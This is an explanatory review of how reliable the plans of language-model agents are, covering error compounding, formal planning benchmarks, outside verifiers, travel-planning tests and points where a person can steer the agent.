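# The reliability of plans made by language-model agents, and what human steering adds

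## What counts as a reliable plan, and where a person can step in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text. On its own it can explain how to book a flight, but it cannot book one. An LLM agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The tools might be a web browser, a code editor or an airline's booking service. On each turn of the loop, the model writes a request to use a tool. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model marks the job as finished, when the budget runs out or when a person intervenes.

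A job can take three turns of this loop or thousands. Longer jobs need a plan, which is a series of steps, written before or during the work, that should lead to the goal. Anyone giving an agent such a job has reason to ask whether the plan will work and whether it is worth getting involved, for instance by correcting the plan or approving each purchase.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). From the outside, the two kinds of failure look the same. A traveller who ends up without a ticket cannot tell whether the agent's plan was bad or the agent made a mistake in carrying it out.

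### Two ways to plan

The simplest agents never write a full plan. In *ReAct* (2022), the paper that named this step-by-step design (from "reason" and "act"), the model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that changes nothing in the outside world. An action calls a tool, and the tool's output shapes the next thought. For example, an agent asked for a flight to Berlin searches, finds that the nine o'clock flight is full, and looks at the ten o'clock.

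In the other design, plan-then-execute, the agent writes the whole list of steps before it starts on any of them: look up the time of the meeting, find outbound flights that land early enough, find flights home, choose a pair, enter the passenger's details, pay, and send the confirmation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes step-by-step acting (ReAct) as adaptive but short-sighted. The agent can change direction after any result, but it can also get stuck in loops, and every call to the model has to process the whole history, which takes a lot of compute. Short-sightedness matters most when steps depend on each other. For example, an agent might buy a cheap outbound ticket and only then discover that every flight home is full. A plan written in advance can put both searches before the payment and run them in parallel. But such a plan is brittle, because if an early step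 fails, the remaining steps may be useless and the agent has to plan again. The guide therefore recommends ReAct for exploratory work in unfamiliar environments and a full plan for well-defined jobs with familiar tools.

In practice the designs blend. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) notes that the component that carries out the plan can range from a short program calling fixed functions to a complete ReAct agent working on a single step of the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between giving a ReAct agent the plan as text, which it can depart from, and having a program enforce the plan's structure. An agent can therefore fail by following a poor plan or by departing from a good one, so plan adherence, the extent to which an agent's actions complete the steps it declared, needs to be measured separately.

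The choice of design also affects how much a supervisor can review. The supervisor can read and change a full plan before the agent does anything, but can see only the next action when the agent works purely step by step.

### Executable, valid, suitable

Suppose a woman in London asks an agent to book her a return flight to Berlin for under £250, so that she can attend a meeting there at 2 pm on Thursday. The plan can fail in three different ways.

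A plan may be impossible to carry out. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) defines a plan as executable if every action's preconditions hold when the action comes up. For example, the preconditions of paying for a ticket are a chosen fare and a passenger's name. A plan to pay first and pick the fare afterwards is not executable, and neither is one that relies on a Thursday departure when the airline flies that route only on Fridays.

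A plan is valid if it is executable and the goal holds after the last action. Suppose an agent picks a flight from London to Berlin that leaves at 11:20, adds the flying time of an hour and fifty minutes, and calculates an arrival time of 13:10. Berlin is an hour ahead of London, so the plane lands at 14:10 local time. The plan is executable, since every step goes through and the airline issues a real ticket, but it is not valid, because the traveller misses the start of her meeting.

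Suppose the agent now gets the time zone right and finds a 6:30 a.m. flight with a Friday return for £140. This plan satisfies the whole request. But she wanted to sleep at home on Thursday night, and she is bringing a case of samples that the fare does not cover. These are unstated needs, requirements she has but did not write down. A suitable plan is a valid plan that also meets these needs.

The failures also differ in when people notice them. A plan that cannot run tends to stop with an error message, often with little harm done. The mistaken time zone might go unnoticed until the day itself. Only the traveller, or someone who knows her well, would see anything wrong with the £140 ticket.

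A more complete request would turn some questions of suitability into questions of validity. If she had typed "home that night, one checked bag", both would have been part of the goal, and a program could have tested for them. But people rarely write everything down, and some needs only occur to them when they see the options. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, whose title reflects the models of its day, observe that real planning problems are often incomplete and people have to fill the gaps with common sense.

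Reading a plan through is a weak way to check whether it meets any of these standards. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that people often give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt even when it could not be executed. Kambhampati's group gives the example of "wedding plans", outlines that nobody means to execute as written, in which readers can easily miss that one step interferes with another. A formal check is more tedious, because it goes through the actions one at a time, tests each precondition against a model of the world, updates the model, and tests the goal at the end. A verifier is any program, test or person that checks whether a plan or result is correct.

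### Why long plans break

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore get all the steps of a 100-step job right about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
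| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the task length at which the success rate falls to some level s, which is roughly ln(s)/ln(p). An agent with p = 0.99 has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with p = 0.999 has about the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Once accuracy per step is high, small improvements in it therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives an everyday example: an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

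The same arithmetic applies to requirements that must all hold at once, even in a short plan. The Berlin trip has at least nine: the right city, the outbound date, arrival before the meeting, the return date, departure after the meeting, the price, the name as printed in the passport, the bag, and enough time for any connection. If the agent meets each with probability 0.95, independently, it meets all nine with probability 0.63. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, uses the term "non-composability" for this gap between doing the parts well and succeeding at the whole.

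The rule assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the agent never corrects itself. Real steps are not independent. One misread date can spoil the outbound flight, the connection and the return flight together, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs and leaves more runs free of errors. Requirements can also conflict, as when the only flights under £250 land too late. If each of nine requirements is met with probability 0.95, the probability of meeting all nine can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95, depending on how the failures overlap. An error may also lead to more errors, since the wrong result stays in the text from which the model continues.

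It is not yet clear whether the risk of failure stays constant over a task. Ord proposed in 2025 that it roughly does, but in February 2026 *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced Ord's earlier idea with a risk that falls as the work proceeds. Zhao (2026) then showed, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that such a fall cannot be established from the usual evidence, a curve of success rates against task length. If half of all tasks were easy and half were hard, and each half had its own constant risk per minute, nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easy half. The curve would then flatten as if risk were falling, even though the risk within each task was constant. A risk that rises within each task could produce the same curve.

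The assumption about self-correction matters most for an agent's user. Suppose an agent errs on one step in a hundred but fixes nine in ten of its errors before moving on. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the chance of getting through a hundred steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls pⁿ "only a baseline" and works through a slightly richer model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. Without repair, about one run in ten avoids final failure over a hundred steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten do. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much depends on catching an error before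 it does harm.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, compare this with ordinary computing, where single bits flip all the time and error-correcting codes repair them. Their remedy is voting. The system asks for the same small step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and faces a single rival, it wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. For this to work, the right answer must be likelier than any wrong one, and the votes must be independent. For example, if every copy of the model leaves out the time zone, they will all vote for the 11:20.

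Some mistakes also can't be repaired. As Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent", and the same is true of buying a non-refundable ticket. Retrying is risky too, because if an airline takes the payment but its reply is lost, an agent that treats silence as failure will buy a second seat.

### Where a person can step in

Human steering is any human input that changes an agent's goal, plan or actions, before the work starts or while it is under way. For the trip to Berlin there are five natural places for it:

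- The traveller can set the goal more fully, or answer a question about it ("Do you need to be back the same day?").
- She can edit the plan before the agent starts, for instance by adding a step that checks the baggage rules.
- She can approve or reject a particular action, most obviously the payment.
- She can take over a step, such as choosing the seat or typing in her card number, and then hand control back.
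- She can check the result, and ask for changes while the airline still allows them.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that offers a control at each of these points. Its approval steps depend on whether an action can be undone. Uploading a file always requires a person's consent, scrolling down a page never does, and a second language model decides whether clicking a button does.

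Researchers disagree about where human time is best spent. Mozannar and colleagues argue for co-planning, in which person and agent write and revise the plan together, because clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes far less work than correcting hours of finished work. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), who built a document editor for researchers and agents to share, argue in *Cocoa* that a strict division between planning and doing is a mistake, since early results often change what the plan should be. The traveller, for example, cannot know whether she wants the evening flight home until she hears that it costs £90 more. Kambhampati's group would rather keep people out of the cycle of proposing and criticising plans. It takes up their time, and someone who keeps prompting until the plan comes right may have supplied the answer. This risk is called the Clever Hans effect, after the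 horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner. In the group's scheme, the user helps to complete the request and programs do the checking.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two jobs a person can do, catching errors and supplying preferences. Anyone who knows the time difference can see that the 11:20 lands too late, and a few lines of code could also check it. Local knowledge helps catch errors too. Mozannar and colleagues mention a user who knows that only the manufacturer's own site officially sells a certain laptop charger, though a better-informed agent would not need that help. Whether a night at home is worth £90 is a matter of the traveller's preference. An agent with access to her past bookings might guess it correctly, but she has the last word.

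As agents improve, people should have fewer errors to catch, but it is less clear why the need for their preferences would shrink too. The two jobs can be hard to separate. When a traveller clicks "approve", she may mean that the date is correct, that the price is acceptable, or just that she wants to get on with her day. A preference can also introduce an error. If she moves the return to the evening and the total reaches £265, the plan suits her better but no longer meets the budget she set.

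The distinction also explains why some tasks have no automatic verifier. A task can have many good answers and still be checkable. Dozens of flight pairs might satisfy the Berlin request, and a program can check any of them by comparing arrival times and prices with a rule. Kambhampati and colleagues call such rules hard constraints, and distinguish them from soft ones such as style or conformity with someone's preferences. For an essay, there is no agreed rule to program. Feng and colleagues say much the same of scientific research, where experts rely on tacit knowledge and there may be no "correct" workflow to verify against. A second language model can critique style, but its verdict is a prediction of what some reader would think, without the guarantee that comes from testing a precondition. A block-stacking puzzle has a complete set of rules, so a program can determine whether a plan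 is valid. A holiday itinerary has rules for opening hours and budgets but none for whether the family will enjoy it, and most of what matters in a research plan is a question of judgement.

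## Formal planning puzzles: from near-total failure to matching specialised planners

Block-stacking and similar puzzles are the strictest test of whether a plan is executable and valid. They barely test suitability, because any final arrangement that matches the goal is acceptable. In 2023 the best language model produced a valid plan for about one in eight small puzzles. By 2026, on a far harder set of tasks, a newer model solved more than the best specialised planning program did.

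### How a formal planning task works

A formal planning task consists of objects, a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the list is false. Each action has preconditions and also effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In the notation that Verma, La and colleagues (2025) use in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, applying an action a to a state s produces the new state

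s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

An action changes the state by removing the facts it makes false and adding the facts it makes true. Researchers usually write tasks in a standard language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file describes the domain, meaning the types of object and the possible actions, and a second gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular task.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind, include a small solved task in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. With simpler names for the blocks, it goes as follows. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and C is on the table. Block D stands on the table by itself. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. Six actions are enough:

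| Step | Action | Preconditions | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unstack A from B | A is on B, nothing on A, hand empty | Hand holds A, nothing on B |
| 2 | Put A on the table | Hand holds A | A on the table, hand empty |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | B is on C, nothing on B, hand empty | Hand holds B, nothing on C |
| 4 | Stack B on D | Hand holds B, nothing on D | B on D, hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up C | C is on the table, nothing on C, hand empty | Hand holds C |
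| 6 | Stack C on A | Hand holds C, nothing on A | C on A, goal reached |

Suppose a model writes the same six actions but puts steps 5 and 6 before steps 3 and 4, so that the plan is to free A, put C on A, and then put B on D. The plan fails at its third action because B is still on top of C when the hand tries to pick C up. Someone skimming the plan could easily miss the problem, since it has the right actions and the right length. VAL, the standard checking program, would report the failing step and its unmet precondition.

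Checking a plan takes a single pass through it, but finding one is much harder because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of blocks. Classical planners are programs built for this search. They explore the states that the actions can reach, and choose where to look next using a heuristic, which estimates how far each state is from the goal.

### The early failures and LLM-Modulo

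Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began giving such tasks to language models in 2022 and turned them into a benchmark called PlanBench. In their 2023 study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, the best model, GPT-4, had an average success rate of about 12% across the domains. Plans often looked plausible but failed the check. Results were worse when the researchers gave actions and objects meaningless names, which should not affect reasoning from the rules. The group argued that the models were recalling roughly similar plans from their training text instead of tracking how each action changed the state.

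*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up experiments in which a model's plans got worse when it criticised them itself, but improved when it received feedback from a sound outside verifier (one that never passes a wrong plan).

Kambhampati's group built its 2024 proposal, LLM-Modulo, on that difference. The model suggests a plan and outside verifiers test it. If the plan fails, the verifiers return the reason, for example that block C is not clear at step 3, and the model tries again until a plan passes or the system reaches a set limit. The verifiers alone guarantee that released plans are correct. If their rules are correct and complete, the system never releases a faulty plan, even if nine in ten of the model's suggestions are wrong.

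Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning model", a model trained to write out long working before it answers. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' account of the tests, such models did much better but were still unreliable on larger tasks and on tasks with meaningless names.

### 360 new tasks

The fullest test of the next generation is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which first appeared in November 2025 and now also covers models from 2026. It uses 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, generated so that no model could have seen the answers in training. PlanBench has at most five blocks in its Blocksworld tasks and never needs more than 16 steps, whereas the new set has up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps.

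Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted as a success, regardless of its length. For comparison, three classical planners each had 30 minutes per task and 8 GiB of memory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, while the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA (204), the planner that earlier studies of language models had mostly used for comparison. The GPT models improved abruptly, from no tasks solved by GPT-3.5 and 20 by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5.

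| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (vehicles collecting samples) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
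| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of eleven tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. It solved 21 more Childsnack tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and without that domain it would have finished ten behind. The lead is also small given that each model gets a single attempt. The model solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, which is probably luck. It is safer to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with the best planners than that it is better.

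Results vary widely between domains. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A person soon sees that the worker must collect enough spanners before reaching the gate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved only 15. Planners like LAMA guide their search with an estimate that ignores the facts an action makes false, so the estimate treats a used spanner as still usable and one spanner as enough for every nut.

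Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and about two-thirds as many Sokoban tasks. Rovers involves coordinating up to 29 vehicles that take samples and photographs and send back data. In Sokoban, the player can push a box but never pull it, so a careless push into a corner can make the task unsolvable. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. This fits Spanner and Childsnack, but it does not explain Miconic, where a lift fetches and delivers one passenger after another. All three classical planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine.

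Length may be part of the reason, since Miconic plans can run to over a thousand steps. GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. Under the previous section's formula for independent errors, a model needs an error rate of about one step in 2,500 to have an even chance of writing a plan that long without an error.

### Taking away the names

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with the names of actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings. "Pick up C" might become "vgk r7". The puzzle is unchanged and a classical planner performs exactly as before, but a model can no longer use background knowledge of blocks, lifts or trucks.

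Every model scored lower on the scrambled tasks, though the strongest dropped least. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on these tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

A model might still recognise a famous puzzle from its structure and recall a strategy for it. To check, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the scrambled tasks. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, and never identified the other four domains. Scrambling lowered its score from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not. Recall may have helped with some tasks, but it cannot explain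 most of the result, because the score fell only slightly in the domains the model did not recognise.

Weaker models depend much more on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reported an experiment in which Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, attempted 40 small Blocksworld tasks with a growing share of the facts and actions renamed. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half the names changed, and 40.0% with all of them changed. The prompt allowed it to answer that there was no plan, but it never did. With renaming, more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

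The 40 tasks were the same throughout, so only the vocabulary can explain the change. The size of the effect is less certain, because the drop from 27 solved tasks to 16 has wide margins of error and the same model solved only 30% of another sample of 40 ordinary Blocksworld tasks. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, and Corrêa's results show why that is wise. Qwen lost about two-fifths of its successes on puzzles with a handful of blocks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6% on tasks that were mostly far larger.

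### What the performance costs

The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues say language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. If a task is already written in PDDL, using a language model to solve it makes little sense in a domain like Miconic. It makes more sense in Spanner, or when the request is in ordinary language and nobody has written the PDDL.

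### Later models and other puzzles

Nobody appears to have published the same end-to-end test for GPT-6 or for the Claude models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *MindTopo* (2026), which uses a different type of puzzle to test reasoning and planning about topological properties, such as whether one thing encloses another. GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as the classical planners on PDDL tasks, averaged 4.2% on the *MindTopo* planning tasks. So a high score on one type of puzzle is weak evidence of ability on another, even when both have exact rules.

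How a model has to deliver its plan also matters. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small grid. In one experiment, the models chose their moves over a series of separate calls. Even GPT-5-Thinking struggled, attempting illegal moves and going round in loops although its instructions warned against repeating moves.

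Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared writing a whole plan in advance with acting step by step, on 50 tasks in five domains. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all older models without built-in reasoning. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned in advance. The best step-by-step agent solved only 40%, although it could inspect the state at any time. The environment did not cause this gap, because an agent could have written a full plan privately and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The result favours planning first for these puzzles, but newer models may behave differently, and the experiment ended each run at the first impossible action, which penalised agents that might have recovered after an error message.

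### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Optimal planning requires a plan with the fewest steps (or, more generally, the lowest cost), which means ruling out every shorter alternative.

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In the smallest task of their hardest set, the goal is to put one block on another. Seven blocks are stacked on the first and three on the second. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and the final move takes two more, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of the 33 tasks in that set, all with the shortest possible plan, while the specialised planner LAMA solved seven.

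That comparison favours the language model in two ways. The classical planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa's test. The tasks can also be solved with a simple method, which is to uncover each block needed and then stack. When the researchers placed two goal blocks in every tower, so that the order of uncovering mattered, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks, and only five of those plans were as short as possible.

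A language model can't guarantee that its plan is the shortest, and the checker VAL only confirms that a plan works. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) found a way to get that guarantee while still using a language model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write the heuristic, which estimates the number of steps remaining, and left the planning to a conventional search called A*. A* always explores next the state with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true number, the plan that A* returns is a shortest one.

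It is enough to prove two things about the estimate: that it is zero at the goal, and that no single step lowers it by more than one. For the lift domain, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is

2W + R + F,

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. A waiting passenger has to board and later leave, which takes two actions, while someone already aboard only has to leave. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger aboard for floor 5, and another passenger is waiting at floor 3, also for floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The shortest plan does take five steps: go to 3, let the passenger board, go to 5, and let each of the two leave.

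The model also wrote a proof of the two properties in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. The check does not depend on the model's judgement, and a proof that passes covers every task in the domain that meets its stated assumptions, however large. The method succeeded in all 13 domains the researchers tested. On 900 competition tasks, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281, while Scorpion, the leading general-purpose optimal planner, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three domains that the researchers had kept private, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. The language model is used only once per domain, and the planner then solves new tasks without it.

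### Wrong plans that look right

In Corrêa's test, the classical planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 115, but a language model's failures are harder to detect. A classical planner that fails usually runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, so its user knows to try something else, whereas a language model may return a complete plan that breaks a rule partway through. About two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts were valid, but users would have needed a checker to tell which ones.

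Corrêa and colleagues count only solved tasks, so it is unclear how many of the 115 failures looked convincing. Bohnet and colleagues give more detailed results. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 17 failures on their hardest set, eight have no recorded plan length. Five of the other nine plans had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan, including one with 1,284 steps. The researchers also rewrote the same tasks as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini 3 Pro then failed on 19 tasks, and 12 of those invalid plans were the same length as the shortest valid plan. A reader who checked only the length of these plans, or their first page of steps, would not have found the error.

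Many invalid plans are relatively easy to catch. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans in its tests broke a rule at the very first action. But as models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and longer plans have more steps where an error can go unnoticed.

Some tasks have no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten of these by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to arrive. The models they tested recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in one of 1,440 runs. These models had no built-in reasoning, but o1-preview, which did, had recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks in an earlier test.

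One possible explanation is that following rules and knowing what is achievable are separate skills. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 short questions about planning. Some questions were about whether an action was possible in a given state or what it would change. Others were about whether a sequence of actions could ever make a particular fact true. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers to the first kind but barely helped with the second. A statistical model with two abilities fitted the results better than a model with one, and strength in one ability could not make up for weakness in the other. To declare a task impossible, a planner has to know something about every state it could reach, and these models did badly on questions of that kind. It is unknown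 whether the same holds for the largest models.

### The case for outside verifiers today

LLM-Modulo rested partly on the claim that language models could not produce valid plans by themselves. Corrêa's results show that this is no longer true. A verifier would have rejected most of GPT-4's plans, since only 12% were valid. It would accept about two in three of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans, on much harder tasks, so the model can do far more of the planning than Kambhampati's group expected.

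Language models still can't guarantee that their plans are valid, so a separate verifier has to check them. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check which plans worked. A verifier also makes retries useful, because the system can stop once a plan passes. If each attempt had an independent 68% chance of success, three attempts would solve 97% of tasks. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that fails on a large Sokoban task will probably fail on it again. Repeated rejections also don't establish whether a valid plan exists.

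Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their agents a critic, another copy of the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it, but this barely reduced failures from impossible actions. Such actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic mainly used up turns, and 15% of runs ran out of them, compared with 0.6% without it. It saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state directly. Stronger models may make better critics, but they could still miss the same errors as the agent.

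Researchers have also begun using verifiers before any plan exists. Verma and colleagues trained a model with feedback from VAL on which action in a practice plan had failed and why, and they report up to 94% accuracy on standard benchmarks. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues had a model write a program that produces plans for a whole domain, together with a Lean proof that the program solves every task meeting the domain's constraints. They obtained such proofs for 12 domains. Once the proof checker has accepted the program, model errors on individual tasks are no longer a concern.

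All of these guarantees depend on the task being described correctly. When Pereira and colleagues ran their checks on the competition's training tasks, they found that one floor-painting task wrongly listed a tile as clear while a robot was standing on it. A plan could have moved a second robot onto that tile and still passed every check. *SokoBench* (2026) points to a similar problem when a model supplies the description. GPT-5-mini had classical planning tools but still struggled with Sokoban puzzles laid out as vertical corridors, probably because it misjudged the dimensions of the map, an error the solver could not correct.

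For most everyday requests, such as the Berlin trip, nobody has written a formal description to check a plan against. A person can act as the verifier instead, if they have the time and knowledge.

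## Trip planning: workable itineraries that miss what the traveller needs

Trips have no formal description, so researchers who test agents on them build a small world that has one. They fill a database with flights, hotels and attractions, each with a price, location and opening hours. The agent searches the database and submits an itinerary, and a program checks the entries. In one strict test from 2026, the best agent seldom booked anything that did not exist or planned a journey that nobody could make in time, but on about half the trips it missed something the traveller had asked for or would need.

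### TravelPlanner and its successors

TravelPlanner (Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known test of this kind. An agent searched six databases and wrote a single plan for a trip of several days. The plan had to fit the request, the available options and common sense. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-4-Turbo met every requirement on 0.6% of the trips.

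Within a year or so, Hao and colleagues had raised the pass rate above 97% by using the language model only to translate the request into formal constraints. A solver (a program that searches for a combination of choices satisfying all the constraints) then picks the flights and hotels. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) take results like this as a sign that trip planning for one person is close to solved.

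Language models have also improved without a solver. In *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters met every requirement on 28.9% of TravelPlanner's trips. After training on 300 synthetic planning problems, it met them all on 46.9%.

*WorldTravel* (2026) counts about three constraints in each TravelPlanner request and sets a harder test, with more than 15. Its 150 trips, in five European cities, depend on timed tickets, closing hours and queues, so one booking can rule out several others. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible itinerary for 32.7% of the trips when it received the details as text, and for 19.3% when it had to read them from images of booking pages. People managed 77.9% on a sample of 30 trips. Most of GPT-5.2's trouble was in fitting the day's plans together. When its text-based itineraries were feasible, its choices of ticket and hotel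 were right about 85% of the time, much the same as people's.

### TREK's 800 requests

Qi and colleagues wrote 800 requests for an invented travel market with 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars in 375 cities. Of these, 533 have a solution and 267 are impossible by design. A third of the impossible requests name a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist. Another third need a direct flight that no airline offers, and the rest have a budget below the lowest possible cost. The agent has to refuse all the impossible requests and give the right reason for each.

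Fifteen agents attempted every request once. They all ran on the same software and differed only in their language model. Each could make up to 15 searches per trip and look up the minimum travel time between two places without limit. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, decide whether a plan passes each test, and a plan counts as fully satisfactory only if it passes every test that applies. Each solvable request comes with a reference plan that meets this standard, which shows that a perfect score is possible.

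GPT-5.6 produced a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%. The median agent scored 6.6%, and the weakest scored 0%.

| Share of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 (second) | Kimi-K2-Thinking (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing invented | 94.9% | 92.9% | 86.9% |
| Physically feasible (opening hours and travel times) | 86.3% | 44.8% | 26.5% |
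| Impossible request refused for the right reason | 97.0% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Requests, implied needs, cities and budget all met | 50.7% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| Every test passed, solvable requests only | 46.2% | 17.1% | 6.6% |

Most agents had serious trouble with scheduling. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely invented anything and was good at refusing impossible requests, but 85.4% of its plans left too little time between two events on the same day, and its final score was 4.9%. GPT-5.6 mostly avoided this problem. Of its plans that met the traveller's requests and needs, about nine in ten also passed every other check.

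The fourth row of the table combines needs that the traveller states with needs that the request only implies, and the implied needs caused most of the failures. GPT-5.6 failed to meet them in full on 53.7% of the requests where they applied. Its next most common failure, on travel times, affected 13.3%.

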